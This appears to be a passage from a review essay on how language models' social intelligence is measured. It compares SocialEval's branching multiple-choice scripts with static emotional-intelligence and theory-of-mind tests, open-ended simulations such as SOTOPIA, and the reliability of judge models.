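Models' low scores on SocialEval in 2025 are not evidence that they are bad at influencing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. In another test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 21 pence more.

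Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to almost nothing.

One of the models in these experiments was a version of GPT-4o, which reached the goal in only 21% of SocialEval's Chinese induction scripts. The difference in format may explain much of the contrast. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and contained many more factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In SocialEval, a model can't win by saying more, because it has to choose among prewritten lines.

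## Does choosing a line predict what a model would say?

Prewritten lines keep the situations identical and allow exact scoring without a judge model. But the model never has to think of a line itself, which is often the hard part of a real conversation. It may not occur to Joan that she can tell Victor about her market stall, but a model playing her sees that line among its options. Chen and colleagues checked whether models choose the lines they would have written themselves, and reported that they did so at only about half of the transitions.

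### Written lines and chosen lines

Chen and colleagues had five models write the main character's next line at 100 transitions in each language. Three annotators judged whether each line was similar in meaning to one of the candidate utterances. If it was, the researchers checked whether the model chose that same candidate when picking from the list. The table gives the results for Chinese and then English, and kappa again measures how far the annotators agreed beyond chance.

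| Model | Written line resembled a candidate (%) | Model also chose that candidate (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 / 64 | 87 / 85 | 0.67 / 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72 / 72 | 84 / 85 | 0.60 / 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72 / 66 | 85 / 82 | 0.67 / 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57 / 43 | 76 / 72 | 0.59 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 / 56 | 72 / 74 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| Average | 67 / 60 | 81 / 80 | 0.63 / 0.51 |

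A third of the Chinese lines and 40% of the English ones the models wrote resembled no candidate, so the script cannot continue from them. I think Chen and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that multiple choice "can effectively reflect" what models are able to write. If a model playing Joan offered to move Victor's furniture in return for the van, it would have to drop the idea and pick one of the two prewritten lines. Its own line might have been better or worse than either, but the annotators judged only similarity.

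The problem grows with each choice in a story. If each line a model writes has a 67% chance of resembling a candidate, all three lines in a story with three choices will do so only 30% of the time (0.67³). In English, the figure is 22%.

The 81% in the second column looks more reassuring, but it needs a baseline. With 2.17 candidates on average, a model choosing at random would agree with its own written line about 46% of the time. The real baseline is probably higher, because some lines appeal to nearly every model. Suppose that models write something like the more appealing of two lines 80% of the time, and also choose it 80% of the time. One model's written lines would then agree with a completely different model's choices

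0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the time. On the other hand, 81% may be close to the highest figure possible, since a model asked to write the same line twice can produce two different ones. Chen and colleagues could have measured both limits by comparing each written line with another model's choice and with a second attempt by the same model.

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of transitions at which a model wrote a line like one of the candidates and also chose that candidate. This share averages 54% in Chinese and 48% in English, and ranges from 65% for GPT-4o in Chinese to 31% for Qwen-2.5-7B in English. A large model's choices are therefore a fair guide to the general direction it would take at a single transition, but a small model's choices are a poor one.

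The annotators' judgements were themselves uncertain. If they gave yes-or-no answers, two annotators disagreed about roughly one Chinese line in six (a kappa of 0.63) and one English line in four. Lines can be hard to judge because tone matters as well as content. "I'll pick the van up on Friday, and don't make me ask again" has the same content as a polite request to collect it on Friday, but Victor might react quite differently.

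The writing prompt may also have raised the match. It gives the model the list of 32 abilities, tells it to use one of them, and sets a target length. The first instruction steers the model towards a line that displays an ability, as the candidates do, though the list is too long to reveal which abilities the writers had in mind. The target length rules out a long reply in which Joan apologises, explains and bargains at once. Models readily write such replies when given no target length, so the match would probably be lower without these two instructions.

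### What shuffling fixes

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of the position bias that SocialEval's shuffling is meant to counter. The small model Phi-3-mini had to say whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It chose A in all four answer orders tested, so it was right only when "heat" came first.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to each of the four positions in a large set of exam questions. In the worst case, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 56.9 percentage points depending on the position. Larger models varied less, and asking a model to think step by step usually helped. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.2 varied by 20.8 points in Chinese but 3.6 in English, while DeepSeek-V4 varied by about 2 points in both. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length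 before answering.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, says, however, that step-by-step prompts fail to eliminate the bias. It recommends reordering the options, which it calls the only workable remedy when a model runs on a company's servers and returns only text.

SocialEval uses both remedies, but its three shuffles can all produce the same order. With only two lines to arrange, this happens a quarter of the time if the shuffles are independent, and the vote then can't correct a preference for one position. Showing each order equally often would be better, and would also reveal the transitions where a model's choice depends on the order, which a majority vote hides.

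### Guessing from the options alone

Shuffling doesn't help if the wording of the right answer sets it apart from the wrong ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. On new questions from TruthfulQA v2, a two-option test of common misconceptions, it was right 83% of the time. On MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions, it scored 39%, where guessing would give 25%. Training makes such clues easier to exploit, so these results show that the clues exist, but not that every model relies on them.

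Models can also do this without special training. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. With the question hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right answer 38.3% of the time. After Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku could often guess, its score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still guessed 51.5% of them correctly. Most of the other models scored barely higher than their preference for certain answer positions would explain. A test that seems hard to guess when it is published may therefore be guessable by a stronger model a year later.

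A model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes using shallow clues, such as one option being the odd one out, from inferring the hidden question. Inferring the question is less worrying, because the model then answers the question that was intended. For example, a model shown only Joan's two lines could infer from the mention of a market stall that she needs the van. If the writers tended to make successful lines longer or more specific, that would be a shallow clue. Chen and colleagues report no test with the story hidden, so the size of this problem in SocialEval is unknown.

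Reasoning models do not seem especially prone to guessing from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared 36 combinations of models and tests. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 when the model saw the whole question, but in only 15 when it saw just the options.

### Good at choosing, worse at writing

The clearest recent evidence that choosing an answer differs from writing one comes from a test of theory of mind. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 900 questions about what one character thinks another thinks, in chains of up to five people. Each model got the same questions twice, once with no options and once with seven.

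| Model | Without options (%) | With seven options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0 | 92.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came last without options and first with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse with options. You et al. point out that options can give a model clues and help it eliminate wrong answers, but can also introduce biases. Because the effect varies so much between models, no fixed correction could estimate from a multiple-choice score what a model would write without options. Chandak et al. also found that several models changed rank when they had to write their answers to science and general knowledge questions.

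These questions have one short correct answer, unlike a remark to a friend. For conversation, the best comparison is *SI-Bench*, in which models replied to real messages from a Chinese social networking app. Annotators rated each model's analysis of the situation and its reply separately, on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.04 for identifying the other person's motive, compared with 5.68 for a human expert, but its reply scored 5.94 against the expert's 6.40. GPT-4o scored 5.63 for motive, about the same as the expert, but only 4.54 for its reply. The expert was a single graduate student, and the ratings for analysis rewarded detail, which models produce in large amounts. Still, a model can evidently understand a message better than it answers it, and a test that provides the replies to choose from would miss this weakness.

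Reasoning first may even make the reply worse. For all eight models, the annotators preferred the reply written directly to the one written after a step-by-step analysis. SocialEval's writing prompt also includes the instruction to explain first, which makes multiple choice more reliable but could put a model at a disadvantage when it writes.

The values a model expresses can also change with the format. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models showed in short answers and in long ones. In SocialEval, models preferred friendly lines when choosing among scripted options, but nobody has shown that they would be as friendly in their own words.

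### Controls for a new test

A new branching test could start by hiding the characters, the goal and the dialogue, and asking which of the candidate lines succeeds. The test makers would show each pair of lines in both orders. Suppose a model ignores what the lines say and picks the first one 70% of the time. It will be right 70% of the time when the successful line comes first and 30% when it comes second, so its average is exactly 50%. The same holds for any other habit of position:

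(accuracy with the right line first + accuracy with it second) / 2 = 50%.

An average reliably above 50% means the lines themselves contain a clue. Ovcharov used the four-option version of this method on 400 of the legal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed right 12% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last, which shows a strong bias toward the end of the list. Its average over all four positions was 36%, above the 25% expected from position alone, so it was also using the content of the options. Test makers would need to repeat the check with each new generation of models.

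SocialEval's ability questions need a different control, one that hides the story but keeps the question and options. The wrong answers often repeat words from the question, and a model can be misled by this repetition, or learn to avoid it, only if it sees the question. If accuracy hardly falls without the story, the model did not need it.

Another option is to show the model one candidate line at a time and ask whether it would work. This removes the effect of the list's order and any clues from comparing the lines. Chandak and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems, where a program could check the model's written answers exactly. On a scale like kappa's, agreement with that check was 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.43 for the one-at-a-time method. The improvement is modest because the model still doesn't have to write an answer itself.

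Their preferred method, answer matching, reached 0.97. The model writes its answer without seeing any options, and a second model decides only whether it means the same as a reference answer. In a branching test, the model would write Joan's line. The second model would then match it to the nearest candidate or to none, without having to judge how good it was, and the story would continue from there.

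However, matching is harder for dialogue than for facts. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their questions to keep only those with a single correct answer. A remark to Victor can succeed in many ways, and SocialEval's human annotators often disagreed about which lines were alike. Any automatic matcher would need to be checked against several people's judgments, especially on lines with the same content but a different tone.

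The larger difficulty is a line that matches nothing in the script. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) describes an interactive story in which the player types freely. A program called the manager can match the player's command to an existing action, or generate new actions and events. This keeps the story going, but two models tested this way would soon be in different stories, and the test would no longer put them in identical situations, which was the reason for using a script.

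A test that keeps its script fixed could instead report how often a model left the script, and give its score as a range. On SocialEval's present scripts, that range would be too wide to be useful. If 30% of Chinese playthroughs stayed on the script and half of those succeeded, the score would range from 15% if every departure counted as a failure to 85% if every departure counted as a success. To keep 80% of playthroughs on the script through three choices, the candidate lines would have to cover about 93% of the lines that models write. The unmatched lines from Chen and colleagues' check would be a good source for the missing branches.

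## How the results compare with static social-reasoning tests

People outscored every model on SocialEval's stories, but chatbots outscored people on several static tests from the same period, sometimes by a wide margin. People still lead on some static tests, so the difference between static and branching formats alone doesn't explain the conflict. The choice of which answers earn credit seems to matter more.

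### What the questions ask

SocialIQA (2019) tests social common sense with more than 37,000 questions. Each describes an everyday event in a sentence or two and asks, for example, why somebody did something or what they will do next. EmoBench has 400 questions about emotions. Some ask what a character feels and why, and others ask which response would work best. SESI (2024) asks how to handle real-life situations. It draws on the psychologist Daniel Goleman's theory, which divides social intelligence into awareness of other people and skill in dealing with them. SESI identifies superficial friendliness as a main reason for models' errors.

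Other tests concentrate on theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ToMBench as 2,860 questions in English and Chinese, covering eight tasks and 31 abilities. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps has mould inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to answer three questions: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. The story doesn't mention what Mary can see, so the model has to infer that she can't see into the closed can.

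A question from the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, a workplace test for people, is very different. A colleague you like has lost his job and starts crying as he tells you, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five options include listening until he calms down, at the risk of being late, and telling him that the meeting is too important to miss. Someone has to decide which option counts as correct, whereas what Mary knows follows from the facts of her story.

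### What recent models score

*Social-R1*, from March 2026, reports the scores below. SocialR1-8B is the small open model Qwen3-8B with extra training in social reasoning. ToMBench-Hard is a new set of 800 questions that experts wrote to defeat shortcuts, such as choosing the answer that repeats words from the question.

| Test | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | SocialR1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
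| SocialIQA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| EmoBench | 80.4 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 70.1 |
| ToMBench | 78.3 | 78.2 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| SimpleToM | 76.4 | 73.6 | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| ToMBench-Hard, questions kept out of training | 44.8 | 40.9 | 39.8 | 62.8 |

Human experts did far better than o3 on ToMBench-Hard, a static test, scoring 89% overall to o3's 59%. The gap is partly due to how the test was made, since its writers were looking for questions that expose models' weaknesses.

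The same caution applies to SoMBench, which *ZenGen* introduced in July 2026. It has 3,481 questions about 284 situations. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of 20 models with 72.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 69.4% and GPT-5.5 with 69.1%. About half the questions are rewritten versions of others, and the makers kept many of these partly because models got them wrong, so a model's error rate on this set shouldn't be read as the share of ordinary social situations it would misjudge.

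The question format made a large difference. Models averaged 94.5% when they had to pick one answer but 55.6% when they had to find all the right answers and there could be several. Small errors add up in such questions, much as they do over a branching story. A model that judges each of four options correctly 86% of the time will get all four right only about 55% of the time.

These averages don't fit the overall ranking. Weighted by the number of questions, the averages for SoMBench's four formats come to 68.6%. But based on the published scores of the top five and bottom five models, the average for all 20 is at most 60.6%, which assumes that the ten models in between all matched the fifth-best. The single-answer questions may well be the easiest, but their reported average of 94.5% is doubtful.

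*ZenGen* also reports that ToMBench is nearing saturation. On about half of its dimensions, at least one model reached 90%. This is compatible with the 78% in the table because different models can lead on different dimensions. A static test can go from difficult to nearly solved within a few years, so the older results below describe the models of their time.

### Two studies in which chatbots beat people

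In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests designed for people. Two tests cover recognizing what someone in a described situation is feeling, and the other three cover managing one's own or another person's emotions. Each model took every test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies of the same tests, and scored higher on all five.

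*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a German situational judgment test about teamwork. The test describes 12 situations, such as a heated argument with a teammate over how to do a task, and asks which of four actions is best and which is worst. Each correct choice earns a point, and choosing the worst action as best, or the best as worst, loses one, so scores run from −24 to 24. People averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5 and the assistant from You.com 16.8, all significantly higher than people. ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) scored about the same as people.

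| | Schlegel and colleagues | Mittelstädt and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, stories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Five emotional intelligence tests | 12 teamwork situations | 153 branching scripts |
| Models | Six, tested in December 2024 and January 2025 | Five chatbots from 2024 | 28 models from 2023 to early 2025 |
| People | 112 to 200 per test, mostly students | 276 applicants for pilot training | 20 graduate students |
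| Answer key | Expert opinion for one test, theory and research for four | Ratings by 109 team consultants | Endings chosen by the scriptwriters |
| Result | Models 81%, people 56% | Three chatbots ahead of people, two level | People 62%, best model 47% (in Chinese) |

The choice of models doesn't explain the conflict, because some models took both kinds of test. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-V3 each averaged 84% on the emotional intelligence tests, well above people, but in SocialEval's Chinese stories they reached the goal 47% and 46% of the time, well below people.

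### Which explanations fit?

The length of SocialEval's stories can't explain why people outperform models on it. Requiring several correct choices in a row enlarges an existing lead but doesn't reverse it. A player who makes each choice correctly 81% of the time would get three in a row right 53% of the time, compared with 18% for a player who is right 56% of the time. If models had chosen as well in SocialEval as they did on the emotional intelligence tests, the series of choices would have put them even further ahead of people.

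Differences between the groups of people explain some of the conflict, but probably not most of it. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 new people, who averaged 62%. Using that average would reduce the models' lead from 25 percentage points to 19. The pilot applicants were a demanding comparison because they took the teamwork test as part of a real selection process, and Mittelstädt and colleagues note that such applicants do unusually well on these tests. Three chatbots still scored higher than they did. SocialEval's graduate students may have been stronger than the average test-taker in the other studies, but nobody has given one group of people both kinds of test.

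The wording of the instructions may also have disadvantaged people. The two Geneva tests ask people what they would think or do, not what would be best. Someone who admits that they would brood over a boss's criticism loses marks, whereas a model has no such habit to admit. The models led by 30 points on each of these tests, and by 18 to 26 points on the other three.

The evidence so far suggests that models' high scores on static tests don't come mainly from having seen the questions during training. The full question lists for three of the five emotional intelligence tests are online, and the models led people by 18, 18 and 26 points on those. They led by 30 on the Geneva test of managing one's own emotions, whose questions are under copyright. If memorised answers were responsible, the lead should have been larger on the public tests. Mittelstädt and colleagues deliberately chose a test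 whose answer key is available only on request. Models could still have seen these restricted materials, since copyright doesn't keep a text out of training data. Their training data also almost certainly covered the theories behind the answer keys, but learning those is more like studying for an exam than copying the answers.

SocialEval's unfriendly goals account for part of the human lead. In the 106 prosocial scripts, people led DeepSeek-R1 by 10.6 points in Chinese and 7.1 in English, compared with 14.7 and 9.5 over all the scripts. About three quarters of the lead remains when the scripts that penalise friendliness most are left out. But even if every human attempt was independent, this remaining lead is only 1.7 standard errors in Chinese and 1.1 in English, so SocialEval doesn't firmly establish that people do better than the best models in prosocial scripts.

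Static tests don't always reward friendliness either. The Geneva test that includes the crying colleague has 20 questions and five styles of handling conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. Each style is the correct answer four times. A model that never chose to compete could score at most 80%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85%, so it must have chosen to compete in at least some of the questions that called for it. But putting a meeting before a colleague's feelings is much milder than tricking somebody into a loss, so this doesn't show that the model would do equally well in SocialEval's antisocial scripts.

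The difference in answer keys fits the results best. In the two studies where models beat people, the keys record the answers recommended by experts or based on psychological theory. Language models are trained on a great deal of such advice and reproduce its consensus well. When Mittelstädt and colleagues asked chatbots to rate how effective each action was, the chatbots' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.78 to 0.87. A SocialEval ending instead records how one writer thought a particular set of characters would react. The human players may also have had an advantage. They were graduate students and the people who built the test were mainly college students, so the two groups may have shared ideas about how such a story should go.

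This explanation also accounts for the results on ToMBench-Hard, where people outscored models even though experts wrote the answer key. Many of its questions depend on who saw what or who knows what, and general advice about dealing with people doesn't help answer them.

The expert keys have problems too. In the ninth teamwork situation, none of the five chatbots chose the experts' best action in any of its ten attempts, although 59% of the applicants did. The chatbots may share a weakness, or the question may have another reasonable interpretation. The emotional intelligence tests were also inconsistent. In four of the five, people who did well on some questions were only slightly more likely to do well on the rest. These four tests scored between 0.41 and 0.57 for consistency among the 467 people, on a scale where 1 means that all the questions measure the same thing.

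Experienced mediators or team consultants could rate SocialEval's candidate utterances without seeing the endings. Their ratings would help show whether the conflict comes mostly from the answer keys.

### Static questions within SocialEval

On SocialEval's static ability questions, people led the best model by only about 3 points, a much smaller lead than in the stories. The players, writers and characters are the same in both, so differences between groups of people can't explain the smaller lead.

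Compounding is only part of the reason. A rough way to remove its effect is to compare the ability scores with the estimated accuracy per choice in the stories, after allowing for guessing:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance).

Guessing would give an accuracy of 25% on an ability question and about 53% on a choice in a story. If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the average person's ability score in Chinese falls from 80.2% to 74%, and DeepSeek-R1's falls from 77.6% to 70%. In the stories, accuracy per choice falls from about 85% to 68% for people and from about 78% to 53% for the model. People lead by about 4 points on the ability questions and 15 on the story choices. The 15-point lead is as uncertain as the estimates used to calculate it, but the difference between the two leads is too large to come only from errors compounding over a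 story.

Recognising an ability and predicting which line will work are different tasks even when there is only one choice, so we can't conclude that branching causes the rest.

The results on the ability questions also show that a static format isn't enough by itself for models to outscore people. The best models scored about the same as people or slightly lower on these questions, but 25 points higher on the emotional intelligence tests.

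### Knowing what Mary knows

SimpleToM, which has no branching, finds a similar gap between inferring what a character knows and using that to predict behavior. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, and the strongest, including GPT-5, were right more than 95% of the time about whether a character knew the hidden fact. But GPT-5 and several other large models did at least 30% worse when asked what the character would do next. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on that question, at 84.1%.

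Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an even wider gap in a small model. Llama-3.1-8B was right 99.4% of the time about what characters knew, but only 28.9% about what they would do. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was making the same mistake repeatedly. For example, it would agree that Mary doesn't know about the mould and then predict that she will report it.

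The model may not use what it has just worked out, or it may predict what a responsible person ought to do, which in Mary's story is the wrong answer. The second explanation would match Shapira and colleagues' finding that training pushes models towards behaviour people approve of. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind helps to separate the two explanations, because the reminder adds nothing about how people ought to behave. It raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, so much of the problem was a failure to use available knowledge. In *Social-R1*'s results, a mental-state prompt raised GPT-5's SimpleToM score from 73.6% to 99.2% and o3's from 76.4% to 96.7%.

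Judging whether behaviour is reasonable is a further step, and help with an earlier step doesn't always improve it. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama a solved question about a similar story, its accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

The gap doesn't always appear. On OpenToM, another theory-of-mind test, the three models that Saxena and colleagues examined did between 0.8 points better and 8.5 points worse when they had to apply what they knew. On DynToM, which tracks how characters' states of mind change, Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the harder kind of question. Scores also depend on how researchers run a test. The same Qwen model averaged 41.7% on SimpleToM in Gu and colleagues' results and 69.4% in Saxena and colleagues'.

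Models can also struggle to work out what somebody thinks. For *Social-R1*, people checked models' reasoning on 80 questions from eight tests. Strong models picked out the relevant facts more than 80% of the time, but they were nearly 25 points less accurate at interpreting what those facts meant for somebody's state of mind. SimpleToM avoids most of this difficulty because it tests only whether a character knows one thing.

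SocialEval's gap between recognising an ability and reaching a goal may have little to do with connected scenes, since a two-sentence story can produce a similar gap. Researchers could try the same reminder in SocialEval by asking the model what Victor believes before each of Joan's choices, then repeating its answer in the prompt. A model reminded that Victor thinks Joan can spare the van should see why she has to mention the market stall. If such reminders raised the goal achievement score, the models would have understood more about the characters than their choices suggested.

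### Does training on static questions carry over?

*Social-R1* shows that training on one static test can improve results on others. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on 700 questions from ToMBench-Hard. They rewarded the models for correct answers and for reasoning in a sensible order: noticing social cues, interpreting them, working out people's goals and then choosing a response. They also rewarded the models for sticking to the facts of the story and not repeating themselves.

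The 8-billion-parameter model's average score over eight tests rose from 58.8% to 72.7%. The gains were very uneven, with SimpleToM up 35 points and SocialIQA almost unchanged. Rewarding only correct answers and the required format raised the average to 70.0%, so about four fifths of the improvement didn't depend on the rewards for good reasoning.

All eight tests are multiple choice, so these results don't show whether the training would help a model in conversation. One finding suggests it might. Before the extra training, Qwen3-8B often referred to the answer options more than five times in the first stage of its reasoning, as if it were working backwards from them. A model can't do this when it has to write its own reply. SocialR1-8B hardly mentioned the options until the end, which suggests it relied more on the story.

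Still, an improvement on static questions might affect only a model's analysis, and on *SI-Bench* good analysis didn't guarantee good replies.

SocialEval would be a useful intermediate test because it requires a model to act on its understanding without writing anything. Researchers could run Qwen3-8B through the 153 scripts before and after the *Social-R1* training. With so few scripts, the goal achievement score would have to rise by around nine points to be convincing. They could then have both versions write their own lines to the same partners, to see whether any gain remains without a list of options.

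## Open-ended simulations and human voting as alternatives

An open-ended simulation has no scripted endings, so a judge, usually a model, has to score each conversation afterwards. The reliability of the results depends largely on the judge.

### Two characters with private goals

SOTOPIA, which Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023, set the pattern for many later simulations. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 40 characters and 90 scenarios, which they checked and corrected. They matched each scenario with five pairs of characters, which gave 450 tasks.

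In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. Both characters know this, but neither knows the other's goal. The buyer wants to pay $80, and the seller wants to get $90. How much they see of each other's profile depends on their relationship, ranging from everything except secrets for friends to nothing for strangers. They take turns, up to a limit of 20, and on each turn a character can speak, gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave.

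No price satisfies both the buyer and the seller, so they cannot both fully succeed. A model's high goal score in such a scenario may mean that it bargained well or that the other model gave in easily.

The judge model then reads the conversation and rates each character on seven scales. The table shows how the scales apply to Joan's call to Victor about the van. The last column gives the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's ratings for conversations in which models played the characters.

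| Scale | Range | What the judge considers | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | Is Joan getting her van back by Saturday? | 0.71 |
| Money and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Has she gained or lost anything of value? | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Are she and Victor on better or worse terms? | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Does she talk naturally and in character? | 0.45 |
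| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Has she learned something new and important, such as the dent in the door? | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Has she been rude or broken the law? | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Has she revealed something she wanted to hide? | 0.22 |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven scales, so even a flawless conversation scores only 5.7, and learning something new counts as much as reaching the goal. The goal score is easier to interpret, and GPT-4 agreed with people more closely on it than on any other scale.

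The original results are now dated. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 for goals, GPT-3.5 6.45, Llama-2-70B 5.38 and MPT-30B 4.10. Llama 2 had matched GPT-3.5 on several static language tests, but in conversation it often lost track of its character or failed to answer its partner, which made the partner do worse too. In one task, two characters had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Both failed because Llama 2 kept ignoring GPT-4's repeated question.

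The partner still makes a large difference in open-ended simulations, so a score means little unless the partner is reported with it. In *SocialRL*'s tests on 259 newer scenarios of the same kind, GPT-5.5 reached its goal 57.0% of the time with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as its partner and 78.9% of the time with a copy of itself.

Zhou and colleagues also had people play the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a model. People scored about 6 for achieving their goals, whether they talked to each other or to GPT-4, and GPT-4 scored 4.85 when talking to people. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly that and ended up paying more. A person with the same target started at $400. The gap would probably be smaller on tasks that weren't chosen for being hard for GPT-4.

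### Scenes from films, with secrets to guess

The situations in *AgentSense* come from film and television scripts, including *The Social Network* and *Friends*. GPT-4o divided the scripts into scenes, extracted the characters' goals and private information, and replaced the original characters with empty slots, producing 245 templates. The researchers filled each template with five different casts to make 1,225 scenarios. Some scenarios have more than two characters or give a character several goals.

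After the conversation, three outside models judge by majority vote whether each goal was reached. In 363 scenarios, at least one character has private information, and the others answer multiple-choice questions about it. *AgentSense* therefore tests both halves of Thorndike's definition after the same conversation, using the goals to test acting and the questions to test understanding.

GPT-4o reached 88.4% of its goals and Qwen2.5-14B 88.1%. Llama-2-7B, at the low end, flirted back when its character's goal was to respond calmly to a woman's flirting. Models did best at managing relationships and cooperating, and worst at competing and resolving conflicts. This resembles their weakness in SocialEval's competition scripts, but competitive goals may be harder to reach because a rival resists more than a friend does.

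Scores on the questions about private information only partly reflect what a model learned from the conversations. GPT-4o answered 76.9% of the questions correctly after the conversations, but it also answered 62% of a sample of 100 correctly before them. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so about 70% of GPT-4o's advantage over guessing came from the background it had read. The three Llama 2 models did slightly worse after the conversations than before them.

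### Forty conversations between the same pair

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) puts the same two characters through 40 conversations in a row. It tests GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 with two kinds of memory.

In the first version, the models received the full text of every earlier conversation. Their goal and believability scores fell along the chain, and GPT-4o's fell fastest. The models began to confuse their current goals with old ones and sometimes confused themselves with their partner.

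In the second version, the models received a 200- to 300-word summary of each conversation. It covered what had happened, which bargaining tactics the characters had used and what they had learned about each other. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 then stayed close to the top of both scales, and Llama 3.1 declined much less than before.

Goel and Zhu conclude from the first version that the models severely lacked social intelligence. The second version suggests a simpler explanation for much of the decline, that models of that time had trouble keeping track of long texts. The summaries added no information to the full record, although they partly sorted it for the model.

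The researchers then wrote five harder scenarios in which the past mattered. In one, a character at a trivia night needs an answer from a friend on the opposing team. A person playing this character reminded the friend of an earlier evening when their roles were reversed and the person gave hints, and the friend revealed the answer. People also drew on the past outside these five scenarios. One person, who needed to borrow $3,000, remembered that the friend was a designer with many drawings to finish and offered to help with them. The friend, who would usually offer $500, agreed to pay $2,000.

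People kept up their goal scores in the five harder scenarios, while models with summaries dropped to between 6.6 and 6.9. GPT-4o scored 5.9 with no memory and 6.9 with summaries, so memory helped it, though it seems to have helped people more.

In a branching script like SocialEval's, Joan's choice on the telephone determines which scene comes next. In LIFELONG-SOTOPIA's chains, the next scenario comes up whatever the characters said in the last one, and earlier scenarios matter only if a character remembers them. For example, a friend who has already given to one charity may refuse to give to another. But GPT-4 wrote the ordinary scenarios independently and the researchers shuffled them, so a model could do almost perfectly by treating each one as new, as Goel and Zhu acknowledge. The chains are a better test of how a model uses a long acquaintance, while SocialEval's scripts better show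 whether it can avoid a mistake that rules out a good ending.

### How far judge models agree with people

While reading the conversations themselves, Goel and Zhu noticed that their judge, GPT-4, was giving believability scores that were too high, mostly late in the chain. They added a checklist of eight yes-or-no items. A character should not:

- repeat the same sentences
- depart from its assigned traits
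- lose sight of its own goals
- keep talking long after the goal is settled
- recite its private goal word for word
- stall
- ignore what the partner said
- open the conversation abruptly or with something unrelated.

Each failed item takes 5 points off the 10-point believability score, so two failures reduce any score to zero.

One person then checked 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on each item, half of them passes and half failures. The person agreed with 84% of the verdicts overall, and with 78% to 90% depending on the item. The person overturned 72 of the 400 failures (18%), including 17 of the 50 on the item about openings. These errors matter because each would have wrongly taken as many as 5 points from a character.

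Accuracy was lowest, at 78%, on the item about continuing to talk after the goal is settled. Some of these errors may come from a mistake in the prompt, which defines 1 as a pass and 0 as a failure but then instructs GPT-4 to give a 1 to a character who keeps talking for several turns after reaching the goal.

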